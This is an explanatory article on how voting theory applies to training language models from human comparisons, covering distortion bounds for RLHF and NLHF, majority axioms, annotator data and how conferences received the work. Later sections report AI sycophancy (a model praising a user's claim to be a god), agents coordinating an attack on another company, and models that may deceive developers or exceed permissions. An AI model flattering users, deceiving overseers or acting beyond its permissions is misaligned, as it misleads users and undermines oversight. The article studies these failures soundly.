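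Pushing this construction to its limit gives a lower bound on distortion:

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

For large η this is (1/2 + o(1))η, or about η/2. The bound covers every rule if each annotator judges one pair. If annotators judge several pairs, a rule might extract more information from the connections between one person's answers, but the bound still covers RLHF, NLHF and any other rule that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

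NLHF matches the bound exactly, and the proof is short. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. At η = 4.6, the shape of the logistic curve implies that a policy with average utility U beats one with average utility V with probability at most

1/2 + 1.149U − 0.49V.

For NLHF this probability must be at least 1/2, so V can be at most 1.149/0.49 = 2.34 times U. The argument also works when developers limit how far the policy can move from the starting model, as long as the rival is under the same limit. NLHF's guarantee then compares it only with policies within that limit.

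### Where RLHF does worse

Without a drift penalty, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. The proof for this case has to use the same approximation twice, so its upper bound is the square of NLHF's:

| How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
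| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

RLHF's true figure lies between the two columns. Gölz and colleagues proved that it is always worse than NLHF's and, for large η, at least about twice as high.

A limit on drift can make RLHF far worse. Here is a small version of their example, with η = 4.6 and three responses:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
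| Utility for 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Response c is clearly the best, but suppose the starting model produces it so rarely that no policy within the drift limit can produce it noticeably often. The choice is then between a and b, and people choose a over b in 69% of direct comparisons. However, suppose the data contain a thousand times as many comparisons of each with c as comparisons of a with b. People choose b over c 4.9% of the time and a over c 4.4% of the time. The reward model therefore scores b slightly higher than a, and a policy with enough freedom to choose between them moves to b, which gives people about a fifth of what they could have had.

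As η grows, such examples get exponentially worse. If developers draw the two responses in a correlated way rather than independently, the loss has no upper bound. NLHF keeps its guarantee in both situations because it uses the direct comparison of a and b.

The same mathematics applies to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, because the site fitted a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model it ranks. They are particularly concerned that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, since the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs visitors see.

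### What the bounds take for granted

These guarantees assume that people who answer inconsistently do not care much. But people can also be perfectly consistent about things that hardly matter to them, as the kidney exchange researchers noted. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. If all of them answer without error, A wins, although B's average utility is 96 times as high. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee when annotators are perfectly consistent, because η is then infinite. But it means the reassuring figure of 2.34 depends on how consistently annotators answer, which someone would have to measure. Annotators may also answer inconsistently because two long answers are hard to compare, even when the difference matters a lot.

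The theory also covers only one prompt at a time and assumes that the model can learn any distribution over responses. The error from limited data becomes small only when the number of comparisons is well above 1/μ², where μ is the chance of drawing the rarest response. If that chance is one in 10,000, a single prompt needs well over 100 million comparisons. A real reward model or preference model avoids this requirement by generalising from similar responses, which the bounds do not account for.

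Collecting a little more information from each person might help. Halpern and colleagues mention the time an annotator takes to decide, which can indicate how strong a preference is, something the choice alone doesn't show.

### The 2026 reply

The exponential loss in the 2025 paper depends on the comparisons coming from a very different mix of responses than the starting model produces. The paper left open what happens when the two mixes match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026). Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

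They measured the mismatch by a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. They studied a version of RLHF that clips rewards, so no learned score can be extremely high or low. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion of this clipped RLHF grows in proportion to η · B, apart from logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is O(η), meaning at most a constant times η, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

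Both papers can be right. Bad cases for RLHF exist, but the reply shows that they require a large mismatch. In the example with a, b and c, the starting model would have to give c a probability below 10^−50 for ordinary RLHF with a drift penalty to produce b 99 times as often as a while keeping c below 1%.

A mismatch of that size can arise because individual texts have very small probabilities under any language model, and differences between two models add up over the length of a text. If another model produced the compared responses and gave each token 28% more probability on average, the logarithm of the ratio would be about 100 after 400 tokens. Many of those texts will mean the same thing, so the practical mismatch may be much smaller than the formal one. Developers can avoid most of the mismatch by collecting comparisons on responses from their own starting model. Reusing comparisons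 from other models, or from much earlier versions, is riskier.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* claims more than the theorem supports. It describes RLHF without a mismatch as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". At η = 4.6, even the optimal guarantee ensures only 43% of the best achievable average, and RLHF's guarantee is within an additional constant factor of that. Typical cases may be much better than the worst case, but neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst case can show how much better.

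*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a LessWrong post, explains an older problem that remains even if the distributions match at the start. A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards responses that are rare in that data. The distortion bounds avoid this problem by assuming that developers have enough comparisons of every response.

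### When RLHF does follow the majority

Others have defended RLHF on the majority axioms. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), Xiao and colleagues looked for conditions on the data under which RLHF satisfies them. One condition is that a single evaluator labels each pair of responses. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of the result, RLHF then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first.

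This is because all margins are the same size when each pair has one label. In the earlier failure, b overtook a because b beat c by 90 to 10. If each pair has one label and the labels form a ranking, the top response has the most wins, the next has one fewer, and so on, so ordering the responses by wins agrees with every label.

The condition often holds if taken literally. For InstructGPT, a single annotator typically ranked several responses to a prompt, which gives one label per pair. The majority for each pair is then just that annotator's judgment. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, and a different random person judges each pair. The three labels agree with all three majorities only 22% of the time, and they form a cycle 24% of the time. RLHF can fit the recorded labels perfectly and still miss what most people want. The result also assumes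 that every response can have its own score.

Xiao and colleagues also proposed a modified loss for data with several labels per pair. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, this loss turns the fit into the Copeland rule, which satisfies the majority axioms but ignores the sizes of the majorities. Under the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues, those sizes are the only evidence in the data of how strongly people feel. A developer may therefore have to choose between following majorities and serving people well on average.

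### What real preference data show

OpenAI found that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportion, the split would be about 84 to 16. The 73% figure does not distinguish differences in values from mistakes, and only differences in values raise a problem of social choice.

Evidence on cycles is much more limited. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem by Liu and others that cycles become almost certain, and describe it as a result about growing numbers of annotators. But if people ranked three responses at random, the chance of a cycle would approach only about 9% as the number of annotators grew. It would get close to certainty if the number of responses were large too. People do not rank responses at random, so calculations like these cannot be used to work out how often cycles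 occur in real data.

Dong and colleagues' experiments, on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, measure how badly a single score fits the combined choices. They do not count cycles either, and the fit can be poor without one. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, there is no cycle, but no set of scores reproduces all three figures.

The most direct evidence on breaches of unanimity comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, whose test used rankings from groups of five people. In the settings described earlier, linear Bradley–Terry rewards reversed between 2% and 15% of unanimous preferences. Those reversals are frequent enough to matter, but five people agree by chance far more often than a large population does, and companies' reward models are more flexible than these.

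All of these figures describe rewards or votes. Testing whether a better voting rule improves a model would require training two models that differ only in that rule and asking a varied group of people to judge them. The published NLHF experiments come closest, but they provide very little evidence about the size of the effect in an assistant that people use.

### Who gains and who loses

Even a policy with a distortion of 1 can treat some people badly, because an average can hide individual losses. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), including Procaccia, therefore calculate what each person gains or loses from a model. They criticize RLHF more harshly than the 2026 reply does, arguing that RLHF "largely sidesteps"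 the problem of reconciling people's preferences.

In their framework, a model repeatedly chooses between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. They summarise the model by its impact, a list of numbers that records how far its choices push each feature up or down compared with tossing a coin. A person's gain is the weighted sum of these numbers, using that person's own weights. Here is an invented example. Half of a model's decisions are between a blunt and a gentle answer, and half are between a cautious and a permissive one:

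| | Weight on bluntness | Weight on caution | Gain if always blunt and cautious | Gain if blunt five times in six and always cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Ben | −3 | 2 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The first policy has the highest total but leaves Ben worse off than random answers would. The second has the highest total among policies that do not harm him. Because gains are linear in the impact, a developer can use standard optimisation methods to find such policies and measure how much the protection lowers the total. Here it lowers the total by 0.08, or a sixth.

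Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the approach with real preferences on kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems. To apply it, a developer must know each person's or group's weights, including how strongly they feel. The anonymous comparisons that companies pool for RLHF do not include that information.

### A failure that developers recognise

Developers may struggle to picture what a breached axiom would look like in a product. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is easier to recognise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet got an answer that treated the claim as a powerful insight.

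*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper at ICML 2026, traces the increase in this behaviour to a gap in average reward between responses that endorse the user's belief and responses that do not. Even a small gap can matter. Suppose annotators choose the flattering response 62% of the time, so that its reward is half a point higher, and the starting model flatters 20% of the time. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the trained model flatters 97% of the time.

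A different voting rule would not solve this. If most people prefer flattery, a majority rule favours it, and NLHF without a drift penalty would flatter every time. If everyone prefers it, unanimity requires the reward model to score it higher. Social choice theory is still useful for separating the bias in the annotators' choices from the effect of the training objective, which magnifies that bias.

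The remedy may be to change what people are asked to judge. *RLHS* (2025) reports experiments in which standard RLHF steadily raised users' satisfaction with a chatbot while their true utility fell, eventually below zero. When the researchers based the feedback on simulated consequences instead of first impressions, true utility improved substantially. This is evidence that changing the feedback can improve a trained model's behaviour, and the work on voting rules still lacks such evidence. The experiments also undermine distortion's assumption that people's choices reflect their true utilities, because annotators can choose consistently and still be wrong about what benefits them.

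### Written principles and checkable tasks

A more general objection is that all this theory concerns a shrinking part of how companies train models. Developers increasingly use written principles to guide the feedback, and train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes an industry shift towards many more goals than the original notion of alignment. By contrast, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current alignment and says that all the leading labs use it. But the company statements it cites are about early systems such as InstructGPT and Google's Bard, so they don't show how much of today's training still depends on pooled human comparisons.

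Many of the failures that worry safety researchers also have little to do with disagreement. Nearly everyone would have opposed the attack on another company that the agents Anderson described coordinated to carry out, so the cause was not a voting rule that weighed people's views badly. A model can deceive its developers or exceed its permissions even if its training objective perfectly summarizes what people want, because it may not have learned to pursue that objective. A model can also lose what it learned from a fair summary. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that further fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training relatively easily.

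Halpern and colleagues reply to the part of the objection about written principles. They argue that a constitution, the document that sets out a model's principles, itself comes from combining people's preferences, and that somebody must still use discretion when its principles conflict. If a user asks for help with a long fast, for example, a principle of respect for personal choices favours helping, while a principle of preventing harm favours refusing. People who accept both principles can disagree about which should prevail, and the company has to either settle the matter in the constitution or leave it to the model.

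This reply is convincing about the problem, but it does not show that every result matters in practice. The distortion bounds apply to large numbers of noisy choices between pairs of responses, and a few employees arguing over the wording of a principle do not produce that kind of data. Methods for choosing representative statements, such as generative social choice, fit this case better because they start from what people write and can produce text for a constitution. The reply also applies less to tasks whose results can be checked. People seldom disagree about whether a program passes its tests, although someone has to decide which tests to write and what an agent may do to pass them.

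## How machine learning conferences received the work

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether it matters to the field, so their decisions give some idea of how the people who develop training methods received ideas from voting theory and game theory. However, a conference can accept a paper that nobody goes on to use, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the ideas were adopted.

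### Papers on human feedback

Before 2024, machine learning conferences only occasionally published work on combining people's judgments. ICML published the study of virtual democracy in 2019, and NeurIPS published the first paper on axioms for fitted scores in 2020. Such work has appeared every year since 2024.

ICLR accepted *Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) for its 2024 conference. The paper restated the Borda result for RLHF and introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data, such as differences between annotators' preferences. In 2025, ICML accepted *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), and ICLR accepted *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), which describes a training method from the same family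 as NLHF. In 2026, ICLR accepted *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* by Kim et al. (2026), apparently a later version of the 2025 work on policies that reflect groups in proportion to their size.

| Paper | Conference | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Conference paper |
| Dai and Fleisig | ICLR 2024 | Workshop paper |
| Conitzer and colleagues | ICML 2024 | Position paper |
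| Munos and colleagues | ICML 2024 | Conference paper |
| *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* | NeurIPS 2024 | Conference paper, spotlight |
| Zhang and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Conference paper |
| Procaccia and colleagues | ICML 2025 | Conference paper |
| Boehmer and colleagues | ICML 2025 | Conference paper |
| Gölz and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Conference paper, poster |
| Kim et al. | ICLR 2026 | Conference paper |

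ICML 2026 added the paper on sycophancy, and the next NeurIPS takes place in December.

A spotlight is an accepted paper that the organisers single out for attention. ICLR gave this status to 380 of its 3,703 accepted papers in 2025, or about one in ten, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*. The spotlight at NeurIPS 2024 went to a paper made up of definitions and theorems, which suggests that its reviewers did not require experiments with language models. Other papers in the table include experiments. For example, Kim et al. tested their method on recommendation tasks and a language model.

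The conferences reject most of what they receive. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions, or 24.52%. ICLR accepted about 32% that year. If conferences accepted social choice papers at the NeurIPS rate, the eight full conference papers in the table would have come from about 33 submissions. The true number could be much higher or lower, so the table doesn't show whether reviewers favoured or disfavoured the subject.

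Public records of rejected papers are incomplete. ICLR's system is the most open, and *Paper Copilot* (2025), a study of how peer review at AI conferences has changed, found review scores there for 11,677 submissions in 2025, including rejected and withdrawn papers. Other conferences publish less, so the study also used partly open records and reviews that people chose to share. Public reviews come disproportionately from papers whose reviewers were eventually satisfied. A rejection also doesn't always reflect on a paper's ideas. In 2026, ICLR rejected papers without a full review if they cited works that did not exist, after at least three people had checked each case (ICLR 2026).

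### Four reviewers and a reply

The NeurIPS reviews of *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) are public, as is the reply by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia. The reviews show how machine learning reviewers judged voting axioms before RLHF was widely used.

All four reviewers found the paper largely correct, and most of their praise was for its research questions. One called the axiomatic approach very relevant to current research. Another welcomed the connection between voting theory and the statistics of choice, two closely related literatures whose authors seldom talk. A third liked the motivation from kidney exchange but thought the paper was not closely related to the NeurIPS community. This reviewer also noted that the paper only analysed an existing method, but still leaned towards acceptance.

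Noothigattu and his co-authors had proved that extra wins for an alternative never lower its position. They presented this as a reason for voters to take part, since the comparisons voters add will pull the result towards their own view. A reviewer questioned how realistic this was, asking why anyone's new data would contain extra wins for an alternative against every other one. In their *Author Response*, they cited their assumption that people compare all pairs equally often. Under that assumption, an alternative whose lead over each rival grows will win more of its many comparisons with each of them. This answers the question for eight types of kidney patient, but not for language models, whose annotators see only a tiny share of the possible pairs.

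A second reviewer thought of the alternatives as competitors and doubted that they would want to take part. For example, the rating system gives a chess player rated 100 almost no chance against one rated 2000. If the weaker player wins one game in a hundred by luck, the stronger one loses points on average and should refuse to play. Noothigattu and his co-authors agreed, but replied that they had voters in mind. A voter cares whether the result moves towards their opinion, and the theorem guarantees that it does.

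Two reviewers also found the paper's version of unanimity too narrow. It applies only if one alternative has at least as many wins as another, and no more losses, against every rival. One reviewer gave an example in which a beats b nearly every time, and against a third alternative a has won 99 of 100 comparisons and b only 10,000 of 100,000. Option a is clearly better, but the condition does not apply because b has more wins. The authors replied that a condition based on the share of comparisons won might work if the fit first gave every pair equal weight, though this could make other cases worse.

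Reviewers asked how common the failures were, and one wanted to know what percentage of datasets would violate the majority axiom. The *Author Response* gives no percentage, but its reply to another reviewer describes violations as very unlikely if the statistical model generated the data. The risk therefore comes from data that do not fit the model, such as comparisons by annotators who disagree about values.

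One reviewer asked whether another rule would satisfy both axioms that the fitted models violate, pairwise majority consistency and separability. Separability requires that when two groups with the same ranking merge, the combined group keeps that ranking. Noothigattu and his co-authors replied that no rule satisfies both axioms. They could prove that every separable rule is a variant of counting each alternative's wins and subtracting its losses, and such a count can go against the majority, as the Bradley–Terry fit does.

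The last main complaint was that the paper didn't cite earlier work. The paper had derived conditions under which the fit exists and is unique, and a reviewer pointed out that Lester Ford had published them for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957. The authors then found that Ernst Zermelo had derived the conditions first and Ford had rediscovered them. They promised to cite the earlier work and explained that they had needed the conditions only as a step towards their theorems.

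The reply led the reviewer who had asked about competitors to raise the score from 4 to 6, and NeurIPS's meta-review recommended acceptance because the authors had dealt with the major concerns. Four reviews of one paper can't show how conferences received all the work that followed, although later research on voting axioms addressed several of the problems these reviewers raised.

### Games between agents

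Research on games between AI agents appeared mostly outside machine learning conferences, at venues such as AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS, which have long published game theory. AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence in general, and AAMAS specialises in systems of many agents.

| Paper | Conference |
|---|---|
| *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* | AAMAS 2021 |
| Conitzer and Oesterheld | AAAI 2023 |
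| *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* | IJCAI 2023 |
| *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | NeurIPS 2023 |

Conitzer and Oesterheld presented their agenda in a track for senior members of the association that runs AAAI, which reflects their standing more than reviewers' judgment of new results. The same conference accepted *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, which studies agents that can make promises and reveal private information only if others do certain things in return. Like the work on program equilibrium, it is motivated by the possibility that computer systems will become much better than people at showing one another how they work.

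The difference in venues has exceptions and partly reflects timing. In 2018, AAAI also published the voting system built from Moral Machine answers. Work on human judgments moved to machine learning conferences once those judgments became a standard part of training language models. Research on program equilibrium has had no comparable link to everyday training.

The exception in the table fits the same pattern, because the paper on similarity included experiments in which policies learned to play. In 2020, NeurIPS had also accepted a paper on cooperation that trained agents by deep reinforcement learning, using a method called RUSP. According to the published meta-review, the two reviewers who supported the paper valued the cooperative behaviour that RUSP produced in several test environments. The meta-reviewer was less sure that the method was robust. They wrote that "not everything is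 about deep RL" and that deep RL had shown severe limitations in games that are not zero-sum. They also agreed with another reviewer that many disciplines had already studied how rational agents learn to cooperate.

At least one person with influence over a NeurIPS decision wanted more attention to the older theory. Two accepted papers are too few to show that a paper on cooperation needs a learning experiment to be accepted there. A game theorist with a theorem about programs that read each other's code may also never have submitted it to NeurIPS.

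### Workshops, contests and journals

Workshops let game theorists take part in machine learning conferences without competing for a place in the main programme. The first Cooperative AI workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2020. Its organisers wanted to connect machine learning with the study of cooperation in the natural and social sciences, and also asked for research on exclusion, collusion and coercion (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2020).

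The organisers interpreted the workshop's theme broadly. Gabriele Farina, Tuomas Sandholm and two co-authors presented faster algorithms for finding strategies that let a team collude in a zero-sum game. Adam Gleave, Stuart Russell, Jan Leike and others presented a way to measure how much two reward functions differ. The workshop brought together researchers on games and researchers on learned rewards, which the main conferences rarely did.

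A second workshop followed in December 2021. It offered to pair doctoral students in their first three years with mentors who would discuss their work by email and video call. One of its best papers, by Thomas Kleine Buening and two co-authors, studied how an agent can work out a partner's goals while they play a cooperative game, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops*.

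Contests attracted people who would not have written a theory paper. The 2023 NeurIPS contest used Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments from DeepMind that tests whether trained agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The contest received 672 submissions from 117 teams. This is good evidence of interest in cooperation as a problem, but entrants had to build agents that scored well and did not need to use game theory.

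The 2024 contest moved to language model agents and used Concordia, a software library for simulating how such agents interact in text. Entrants had from 18 September to the end of October to develop an agent, and could apply for computing credits. The organisers announced the winners at NeurIPS in December. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk among them.

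Social choice researchers have also kept publishing for their own community. *Generative Social Choice* appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2024, two years before the *Journal of the ACM* published it. Halpern and colleagues wrote their June 2026 survey for *SIGecom Exchanges*, a newsletter for researchers in economics and computation. These readers already know what a Condorcet winner is, so Halpern and colleagues use the first pages to explain RLHF. Machine learning researchers have also sought out economists, inviting them to speak at a 2025 ICML workshop on human feedback.

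### How the authors changed their case

When a reviewer of the first axioms paper asked about alternatives to statistical fitting, the researchers replied in 2020 that fitted models seemed more appropriate than counting wins and losses for the uses they had in mind, partly because fitted models predict choices more accurately. They did not present their results as a reason to abandon fitting.

Four years later, Procaccia and a mostly different group of co-authors were more critical. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* concludes that the prevailing practice of RLHF is "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint" because fitting a reward model can violate even unanimity when the model has to be linear, a restriction the 2020 paper did not cover. The group also saw the many papers others released in early 2024 as a sign that the agenda was important.

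Outsiders then asked how serious such flaws could be. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed that RLHF performs well in practice although it violates almost all the basic axioms, and set out to resolve this paradox. Nika Haghtalab's work also became more favourable to RLHF within a year. She co-wrote the 2025 paper on distortion, with a subtitle about whether preference optimisation optimises for preferences at all. In the subtitle of its 2026 sequel, RLHF is described as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

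The 2026 survey shares four authors with the 2024 axioms paper and keeps its theorems, but it puts more weight on developers' choice of methods. Halpern and colleagues present social choice as a way to find failures in how training combines feedback, and as a source of other methods for developers who want different results. They describe the Borda count's tendency to favor broadly acceptable answers as a trade-off that developers may or may not want. This difference is partly due to the type of paper, since a survey has less need than a conference submission to argue that existing methods are flawed.

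Smaller changes moved toward practical relevance. In the January 2025 preprint of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia and colleagues motivate the topic by saying that training data are not necessarily balanced in the types of questions and answers they include. The version they published at ICML later that year names two causes of imbalance, deliberate manipulation and accidental repetition. Almost any dataset is unbalanced in some way, but a developer can check for these two causes. The abstract does not explain the change, which may or may not have come from reviewers.

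### Who uses the work

Other theorists wrote most of the papers that build on these results. They have shortened each other's proofs and found wrong numbers in them, as in the follow-ups to the 2024 axioms paper by Hollender and Kraiczy and by Nasipuri and colleagues. This shows that the results are holding up, but it is little evidence of whether anyone trains models differently because of them.

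The subject is already being taught. A Stanford online textbook on learning from human preferences has a chapter on it, *Aggregation*, designed for four 50-minute lectures and a discussion session. The first lecture includes 20 minutes on Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and 10 on their implications for alignment and RLHF. The chapter also covers Community Notes, a system that combines the views of people with different perspectives to moderate social media posts. At NeurIPS 2025, the two-and-a-half-hour tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) included 35 minutes on pluralistic and collective alignment. Two of the four presenters, Mitchell Gordon and Adam Kalai, listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

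Another course brings in social choice just after it introduces the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* explains that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else to one number, then uses social choice to show where utility theory fails. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the book, also co-authored the 2024 position paper. He had argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, in *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, that computer scientists should use what economics and other social sciences already know about human feedback. His course is therefore good evidence that the position paper's group included someone who could reach people who train models, but not that the paper persuaded people outside that group.

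NLHF has come closest to use in actual training. Several later papers have developed new algorithms for it, including *Extragradient Preference Optimization* and *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. The latter uses no-regret learning, a technique from game theory in which a player adapts so that, over many rounds, it does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. Most of the researchers behind it worked at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and the lead author, Zhang, divided his time between Tencent and the University of Illinois. Their work shows that Tencent thought the method worth investigating, but not that any of its products use it.

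Developers can also follow a voting rule without adopting voting theory. Those who keep only the majority's choice on each pair are in effect using the Copeland rule, but according to Halpern and colleagues they do this because they regard the remaining disagreement as noise, so it does not count as adopting social choice theory. Better evidence would be a company document that names a voting rule or axiom and explains the choice. OpenAI's 2024 statement about using its grant prototypes came close, but it named none of them.

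Some researchers who study human feedback think it is too early to choose a voting rule. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural science showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, form preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and understand the same question differently. They note that these problems are common in judgments about values, where social choice also has the most to offer. They think researchers should check whether annotators' answers measure anything before deciding how to combine them.

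Voting theorists can accept the warning, because every axiom in the table's papers takes the ballots as given. A rule that satisfies unanimity will preserve a unanimous answer even when the answer is a reaction to the question's wording. But a company that trains on human feedback can't wait for perfect measurements, because it has to combine whatever answers it collects.
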